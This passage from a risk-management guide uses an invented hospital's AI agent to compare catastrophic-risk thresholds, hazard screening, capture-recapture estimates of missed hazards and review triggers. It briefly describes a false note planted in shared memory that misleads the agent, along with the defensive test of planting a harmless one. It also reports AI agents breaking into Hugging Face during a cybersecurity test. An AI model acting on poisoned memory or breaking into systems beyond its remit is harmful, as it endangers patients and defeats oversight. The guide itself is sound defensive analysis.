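California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), defines catastrophic risk for developers of the largest models as a foreseeable and material risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model. The risk must be that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident the model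 must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, which makes the definition look much wider than it is.

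The word "storage" in the law covers one latent hazard, a dangerous model sitting unused on a server, so a developer can't ignore it. The word refers to storing the model, so it doesn't cover a hospital's stored conversations.

The severity thresholds differ enormously. The table includes the UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison.

| Source | People | Money |
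|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No general figure | No general figure |

An accident that killed 500 people could count as catastrophic under SB 53 and still be too small for OpenAI's own framework.

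### Four hazards under each rule

The invented hospital's log includes these four hazards:

- **Weapons assistance:** someone uses a hospital account to get help with a biological weapon.
- **Patient logs:** conversations accumulate until a thief could take 36.5 million of them.
- **Poisoned shared memory:** a false note about urgent referrals misleads the agent in many patients' cases.
- **Staff dependence:** clinicians gradually check the agent's letters less carefully, and new doctors never learn to write their own.

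The table shows what reviewers would probably do if they applied each rule literally to this hospital. Some entries are debatable because the rules were not written for hospitals.

| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Shared industry list | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Patient logs | Drop: too little harm | Drop: not catastrophic | Drop: no category | Unclear: affects privacy, but only locally | Drop: a human thief, not the model, does the harm |
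| Poisoned shared memory | Drop: too little harm | Drop: not catastrophic | Drop: no category | Unclear: affects health, but only locally | Probably drop: wrong conduct |
| Staff dependence | Drop: slow and reversible | Drop: not catastrophic | Drop: no category | Unclear: weak link to advanced capabilities | Drop: no single incident |

The patient logs fall far below the threshold in OpenAI's rule. If a theft cost $1,000 for each of the 2 million patients, the total would be $2 billion. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is 100 times as much.

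The poisoned memory in the earlier example comes closer to the thresholds. One false note led to 2,700 wrong referral decisions in 90 days. If 2% of those led to serious injury, 54 patients would be hurt, more than SB 53's figure. The reviewers would still probably drop the hazard, because a wrong referral is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. But if an attacker planted the same note at 1,000 hospitals that use the same supplier, 54,000 patients would be seriously injured at the same rate, far above OpenAI's threshold. A hazard can therefore look too small to each hospital but be large enough for the supplier to act on, and the supplier may never hear about it.

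Staff dependence is the easiest hazard to dismiss because no single event marks it. Reviewers who drop it should at least assume a higher miss rate for clinicians in every other analysis that relies on them to catch errors, including the one for the poisoned memory.

The hospital should not adopt any of these rules. They suit a developer deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. At the hospital, they would set aside three hazards that staff can do something about and keep only the one that depends mostly on the supplier.

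### Screening by frequency and severity

Analysts in nuclear power and aviation set aside an event if its frequency is below a stated limit, and the limit is lower for more severe outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and that AI frameworks deal more with deliberate misuse.

The invented hospital could still write such a rule. Suppose its reviewers set aside an event that could seriously injure one patient if they expect it at most once in 1,000 years, and an event that could harm more than 50 people if they expect it at most once in a million years. They would keep the patient logs, because they put the chance of a breach at about 1% a year, and the poisoned memory, because two notes a year already come from hidden instructions. Staff dependence has no frequency to estimate, but they would keep it too because it is already happening.

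The hospital's reviewers might set aside weapons assistance. Suppose they guess that the chance of someone causing mass harm through the hospital's account is one in two million each year, which is below the limit. If the supplier has 10,000 customers with the same risk, the chance across all of them is about one in 200 a year. The hospital can therefore reasonably set this hazard aside only if the supplier keeps it in its own review.

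The same arithmetic applies within one hospital. Suppose the reviewers drop 200 scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a year:

200 × 1/1,000,000 = 2/10,000 a year

The chance that at least one of the scenarios the hospital dropped as negligible will occur is about one in 500 over ten years, or about one in 5,000 a year. If the hospital's limit for all such events together is one in 10,000 a year, the dropped scenarios alone amount to twice the limit.

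The scenarios may share causes, but the expected number of events is still the sum.

Aviation regulators started with a limit of one in 10 million per flight-hour for all catastrophic system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the limit equally among them, so each failure has a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

The hospital would struggle to copy this. If it allowed the dropped scenarios a tenth of its total limit, each of the 200 would have to be rarer than one in 20 million a year. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of an AI agent that precisely. A cut-off can also lead people to split hazards, knowingly or not. A scenario with a chance of five in a million stays on the list, but if someone writes it up as ten variants of one in two million each, all ten fall below the cut-off.

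It is more practical to group scenarios before screening them, for example by the store they involve or the barrier they rely on. Twenty scenarios at one in a million each add up to one in 50,000, so the hospital would keep the group. The reviewers can then look for one measure that deals with the whole group, such as a shorter retention period.

### Harm beyond a baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a system adds beyond what would happen anyway. If a model provides only information people could find with a search engine, refusing to answer protects hardly anyone and makes the model less useful. A developer also cannot remove risks that come from other companies' models.

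Anthropic takes this argument further. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, because the least careful companies would set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen. Because of this argument, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

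The effect of a marginal test depends on whether the baseline moves. OpenAI and Anthropic both use some fixed baselines. For its "net new" criterion, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. For its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world with only the best models of 2023. If developers instead compare each model with whatever is already available, each release raises the baseline for the next, a result the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

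Suppose the industry accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the current risk. After ten releases that each add the full 10%, the total risk is 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every release passed. If the 10% limit were measured from a fixed baseline instead, the second release would fail, because the total would be 21% above the starting point.

OpenAI's moving-baseline clause has some protection against a gradual decline in standards. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The announcement is the most useful condition because it lets outsiders count how often OpenAI lowers its safeguards. The other two are weaker, because several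 increases in risk can add up even if each is too small to be "meaningful", and a company can stay more protective than the least careful developer while its own standards fall.

Using a fixed baseline can also waste money. If dangerous information really has become available everywhere since 2021, safeguards chosen against a 2021 baseline may no longer help anyone. A sensible approach is to use marginal risk to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth having, and total risk to decide whether the situation is acceptable.

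The hospital's reviewers should compare each new data store with what the hospital held before it had the agent. Someone could argue that the conversation logs add little risk because a thief could already steal the 2 million patient records. Without that fixed baseline, someone else could then cite both the records and the logs to excuse the memory notes.

### The case for short lists

Each hazard on a developer's list takes so much work that no company could cover 300 of them. For biological weapons, OpenAI uses tests developed by specialists to check whether a model can help at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. It also has to maintain a threat model, set thresholds and prepare safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about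 20%.

A short list also makes it harder to evade a decision. A company that publishes its thresholds in advance can't easily change its mind when a launch is near. OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that this works. In August 2026, after finding that Astra might be near the highest cybersecurity threshold, the company paused a significant number of research workloads until they could meet a stricter security standard. A long list of loosely worded concerns probably would not have led to that pause.

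These are good reasons for a developer to keep a short list of risks that get exceptional treatment, but less persuasive reasons to stop looking for others. Cybersecurity was already on OpenAI's list when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity capabilities. A short list also doesn't guarantee thorough testing. In July 2025, CSET cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed had reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

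A company is also not fully accountable if it publishes only the hazards it kept. CSET notes that the EU Code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier which hazards it set aside, as well as which it tests for.

The invented hospital can combine the two approaches by fully analyzing the 75 groups with the highest estimated harm and recording a short reason for setting aside each of the other 225. At ten minutes each, the reasons would take 37.5 hours to record.

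### What a screening record must contain

A reason such as "low risk" for dropping a hazard is too vague to check. OpenAI commits in its governance framework to documenting why it accepts a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. A record for a dropped hazard needs the same information, because the decision will stay in force long after the people who made it have moved on.

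When a review sets a hazard aside, it should name the barriers that decision relies on, and the reviewers should ask whether they would still drop the hazard if those barriers had failed.

The rule also needs a version number. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and the May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who reads "below the supplier's threshold" a year later needs to know which version of the threshold applied.

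Here is the invented hospital's record for weapons assistance:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard, in its original wording | Someone uses a hospital account to get help with a biological weapon |
| Decision | The hospital sets it aside, and the supplier keeps it |
| Rule and version | Hospital screening rule, version 1: drop events that could harm more than 50 people if expected no more than once in a million years |
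| Estimate and its source | One in two million a year, guessed |
| Scale of the estimate | This hospital group only; about one in 200 a year across 10,000 similar customers |
| Baseline | Tools available to staff before the hospital had the agent |
| Group and running total | Misuse of staff accounts; the total for all dropped scenarios in the group is 0.8 in a million a year |
| Barriers relied on | The supplier's filters and the hospital's login checks |
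| If those barriers failed | The hospital would keep the hazard, so the supplier must confirm every month that it has tested the filters |
| What would end the decision | The supplier weakens its filters, the group total passes one in a million, or the agent gains access to laboratory ordering |
| Decided by | Head of IT security |
| Checked by | Chief pharmacist, who can put the hazard back on the list |

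## Judging how complete the hazard list is and when to reopen it

The invented hospital's log has 300 entries, but its reviewers don't know how many hazards they missed. In other kinds of work, researchers have measured how many hazards people miss by comparing their lists with the hazards someone else found, and trained people often missed about half.

### How much trained people miss

Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, studied six construction crews. On average, the crews named 38% of the hazards before work began. The researchers then gave them prompts based on types of energy, along with a way to score their safety meetings, and hazard recognition improved by 31%. The crews started the new method at different times, so those still using the old one served as a comparison.

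The same researchers also tested a board on which crews recorded hazards under energy prompts, both while planning a job and while doing it. Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014), in *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique*, report that six crews on two US projects increased the share of hazards they named during planning from 54% to 77%. They named another 6% once work had started, which still left about a sixth unnamed. *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition*, a summary by the Construction Industry Institute, which funded the research, gives the starting level as less than half, which is consistent with the 38% but not the 54%.

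Designers have a harder task because they work from documents. For *Measuring and improving designer hazard recognition skill*, Hallowell and Hansen (2016) observed the construction of 12 typical parts of buildings and other structures, and interviewed people to establish which hazards were present. They then gave 17 designers only the design documents. About 25% of the hazards were latent in the design, so nobody could have recognised them from the documents. The designers found 51% of the rest on average, or 38% of the total. Those with experience on construction sites did 45% better than those without, and a brief introduction to energy prompts improved results by 27%.

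The hospital's reviewers also work mostly from diagrams and contracts. If a quarter of their hazards are latent in the same way, even a perfect team would find only 75% of them before the agent starts work. The reviewers should hold another session after the first few weeks of use and include someone who has watched staff use the agent. They could also base their brainstorming prompts on data, instructions, knowledge and compute instead of types of energy, though the construction results don't show that these would work as well.

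All of these percentages are probably too high because the total can't include hazards that everyone missed.

### Two teams, two lists

In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two teams' work with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported type. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although the team members worked in the hospitals where these incidents repeatedly occurred.

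Changing the method can make as much difference as changing the team. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, held two workshops on the same day at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five staff did a structured what-if review in two hours. Another group with the same mix of jobs used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service.

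| | What-if review | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The totals for shared risks differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed as one. The FMEA group gave 12 risks, including recording the wrong dose, the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The what-if group had no full match for any of them.

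Both groups largely missed communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a serious problem. The diagram left out communication with other services because it covered only work under the service's direct control. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the method, and it never reached the final list. A hospital should log topics left out like this and return to them later.

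This was a small study of people new to both methods, and the two workshops differed in length and participants as well as method, so it can't establish which difference mattered most. Still, the results show that one afternoon with one group is a poor basis for calling a hazard list complete.

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants analysing safety-critical software were 12% more effective on average with STPA than with FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. If the hospital has time for two analyses, the low overlap in the hospital studies is a reason to use both methods instead of repeating STPA.

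### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two teams' lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards neither team found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, a UK Atomic Energy Authority paper, Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

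Suppose two of the invented hospital's teams examine the agent's memory service without talking to each other. Team A lists 40 hazards and team B lists 35, with 14 in common. Team B has found 14 of team A's 40, or 35%. If it has also found 35% of all the hazards, its 35 hazards imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 35 / 14 = 100

The joint list has 40 + 35 − 14 = 61 hazards, so about 39 are missing.

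The estimate depends heavily on the count of 14 matches, and someone has to decide which entries match. "The agent saves a wrong dose" and "notes contain clinical errors" could count as one hazard or two. With 16 matches, the estimated number of missing hazards falls to about 28, and with 12 it rises to about 54. Even if everyone agrees on the matches, the 95% range for the total is roughly 68 to 127 because of chance alone.

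The small numbers also introduce a bias, which a formula by Chapman partly corrects by adding one to each count:

(41 × 36) / 15 − 1 = 97

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors looking for software defects. Chapman's formula was the best of six methods for deciding whether to reinspect the software, and using it worked better than never reinspecting. But *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that capture-recapture methods sometimes give extreme over- or underestimates, so a single result may be badly wrong.

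### Why the estimate is usually too low

The simple formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the memory service has 100 hazards, and that each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each team lists 35 easy hazards and 5 hard ones. About 25 hazards appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 40 / 25 = 64, and the combined list has 55 hazards, so the teams would think they had missed 9 when they had missed 45.

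Hazards that neither team could have found don't affect the estimate. If the service had another 50 of them, both lists would be the same. Latent hazards are likely to be in this group. For instance, both teams might work from a system diagram that leaves out an old backup.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If team A consists of security specialists and team B of pharmacists, their lists may overlap very little because they look for different things, and a small overlap raises the estimate. This may have happened in the warfarin study, where Potts and colleagues estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the two groups had found about 110. In most reviews, though, the teams share training, documents and assumptions, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

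Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the method on two companies competing for a UK defence contract. Each company kept its own hazard log, and independent safety auditors compared the logs twice:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | In common | Joint list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

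Part of the improvement came from the project getting smaller. The midway figures include hazards from optional features that the customer later dropped. Without those features, the estimate was 68 hazards, and 56 had been found. Different auditors also did the second comparison, and they may have matched entries more generously.

The final figures suggest that only one hazard was missing. But both companies worked from the same requirements and safety standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they could easily have shared blind spots. The comparison was still useful because it revealed specific omissions. Only one company had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed poor ventilation. The hospital would get the same benefit from comparing its two lists, even if it never calculated a total.

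### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can produce a second list in minutes, so reviewers may want to use one as team B. Nair, Court and colleagues tested this in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), on software that plans radiation treatment for cancer. Experts had already analysed the software twice, finding 290 possible failures the second time. Staff who knew the software well then used four language models to look for more.

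The models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 67 as duplicates and 44 as meaningless or irrelevant, such as a failure involving a type of scanner that the software doesn't support. This left 79 that the earlier analyses had not included. The three that the experts rated most serious were about responsibility: someone skips a quality check, staff leave a task to others without saying so, and nobody is assigned to check the outlines the software draws on a scan.

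These are useful additions, but some are less new than they seem. The earlier analysis had already listed a missed physics check, and Nair and colleagues distinguish the skipped quality check mainly by its cause. The study also had no comparison group, so the same staff might have found some of the 79 in another session without a model. One candidate they rejected as too vague, "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions", is a real danger in many hospitals.

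Models working alone have done worse. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* reports that the output of four models scored above 86% for similarity to the reference worksheets, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios made sense. A reviewer who judged the worksheets by how professional they looked would have been misled. The models also suggested mostly procedural safeguards.

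Prompting and structure seem to help models identify hazards. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, describes a HAZOP of a transportable water-production system. The model worked through several steps with examples to follow, and system experts reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The paper treats the model as support for the early stages of a HAZOP and advises caution elsewhere. *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* describes a similar workflow for a manufacturing system, with engineers checking each stage. The workflow produced a better hazard list than a plain request to a model and took experts less time than a workshop, but the list was less complete than one by experts alone.

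The missing hazards are often local. *HARNESS* (2025), a system for high-risk work at US Department of Energy sites, scored 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 for completeness, partly because its reports missed risks specific to a facility. This is weak evidence, because another model did the scoring and it covered only 20 reports. The pattern is still plausible, because a model can't identify the invented hospital's forgotten prescribing permission unless somebody gives it the permission list.

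Models are also poor at rating hazards. In Nair and colleagues' study, the models' average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 from the experts. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 cases from the car industry. The models often described hazards plausibly, but the best scored only 0.261 out of 1 at assigning the industry's safety levels. Asking them to reason step by step often made the ratings worse. Some of the models in the other studies are now well behind the best available, so the hospital should test its own model before relying on these error rates.

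The order of work probably matters as much as the model. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from a model's list tend to think within its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it didn't mention. Managers may also allow less time because the first draft took minutes. Siddique theorizes that these effects multiply. If three of them each reduced a reviewer's chance of finding and keeping a hazard by 20%, that chance would fall to 51% of its original value (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

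This theory uses estimated inputs, and Siddique hasn't tested it in an experiment. The remedy takes little effort, though, so the hospital's teams should still finish their own lists before asking the model what they missed. They should also check the model's entries before using them in a capture-recapture estimate. If team B added 20 invented hazards that matched nothing on team A's list, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 157.

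### When to reopen the review

In the US, the OSHA process safety standard that omitted West Fertilizer's ammonium nitrate has two rules for reopening a hazard analysis. A company must update and revalidate its analysis at least every five years, and it must have a written procedure for "management of change". Before the company changes a chemical, technology, equipment or procedure, it must consider the technical reason for the change, the effect on safety and health, and who must authorise it. It must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts.

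Five years between full reviews is too long for the invented hospital, because its conversation store fills in two years and its supplier may replace the model several times a year. Shebl and colleagues warn that FMEA results in health care are valid only for a limited time. A full review every year, with partial reviews after changes, would be more sensible.

Management of change suits AI better, except for the OSHA rule's exemption for a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one. A supplier might call a model update a replacement in kind because the name, price and connections stay the same. The hospital should never accept that description, since the new model may behave differently with every tool and stored note.

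The EU Code of Practice has triggers designed for AI. Developers who follow it must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss. For their most capable models, developers must normally update the report at least every six months. The hospital's contract should already require notice of any change to the model, and the hospital can also ask for the reason.

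Both sets of rules work best when somebody decides to change something. A stored hazard can grow without any decision, as the conversation logs do every day, so the hospital also needs triggers based on quantity and access:

| Trigger | Invented hospital's limit | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| A store passes a set size | 40 million conversations or 165,000 memory notes | Check that deletion works, then repeat the worst-case estimate |
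| Retention gets longer | Any extension | Repeat the attempt to identify patients from 200 coded histories |
| Memory becomes shared | Another agent or organisation can read or write notes | Plant a harmless false note and look for it from the new account |
| A compute quota rises | More than 600 agents, or more than 50 million tokens on a task | Test the code-running tool at the new limit |
| A new model can read old data | Any new model, before it gets access | Repeat the identification and memory tests |
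| A safeguard fails its test | Any failure | Reopen every entry that relies on it, including those set aside |
| Another organisation reports an incident | Same supplier, or a similar tool | Search the hospital's own records for the same problem |

The size limits are about 10% above normal. If deletion stopped completely, the memory notes would pass their limit in three days, but the conversations would take 70. The records office's daily figure for the age of the oldest log would show the problem much sooner.

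A program should watch the first four limits, because staff who want a larger quota or longer retention have little reason to report themselves. Most triggers should reopen only the entries they affect. If every small change led to a full review, people would soon start calling changes too minor to mention.

### A rule for stopping

The hospital also needs a rule for when to stop looking for hazards. Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* suggests that, at a minimum, analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. The hospital could therefore require analysts to examine every store, data flow and control action inside the boundary with a named method, and to log anything still unexamined. It could also require the joint list to contain at least 80% of the estimated total number of hazards.

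With 61 of an estimated 100 hazards found, the two teams would have to continue. Suppose a third team then uses STPA and lists 30 hazards, of which 21 are already on the joint list. The new estimate is 61 × 30 / 21, or about 87. The joint list now has 70 hazards, just over 80% of the new estimate, so the hospital can stop.

If the person comparing the lists had found 20 matches instead of 21, the joint list would have 71 hazards out of an estimated 92, or 78%, and the teams would have to keep searching. A tired team could easily count one more pair as a match so that it could stop. Someone outside the teams should therefore do the matching, without knowing how many matches the teams need to stop.

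The rule can also fail badly when some hazards are hard to find. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard hazards, the teams had found 55 of an estimated 64, or 86%, so they would have stopped with 45 hazards still missing.

The estimate also gives a wrong phone number the same weight as a wrong dose, so a list with 80% of the hazards may cover much less than 80% of the possible harm. The hospital could partly correct this by requiring another session whenever the latest one finds a new hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone. That would take more time, and a team that had run out of ideas would still be allowed to stop.

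Incidents provide a check that doesn't depend on the teams' own lists. After six months, the hospital could calculate what share of the incidents and near misses involving the agent were of a type already in the log. By this measure, the antibiotic teams would have scored 59%. But staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong, and a latent hazard may cause no incidents for years. A high score would therefore be good evidence that the log covers everyday errors, but very weak evidence that it covers latent hazards such as the old backup that nobody has opened.
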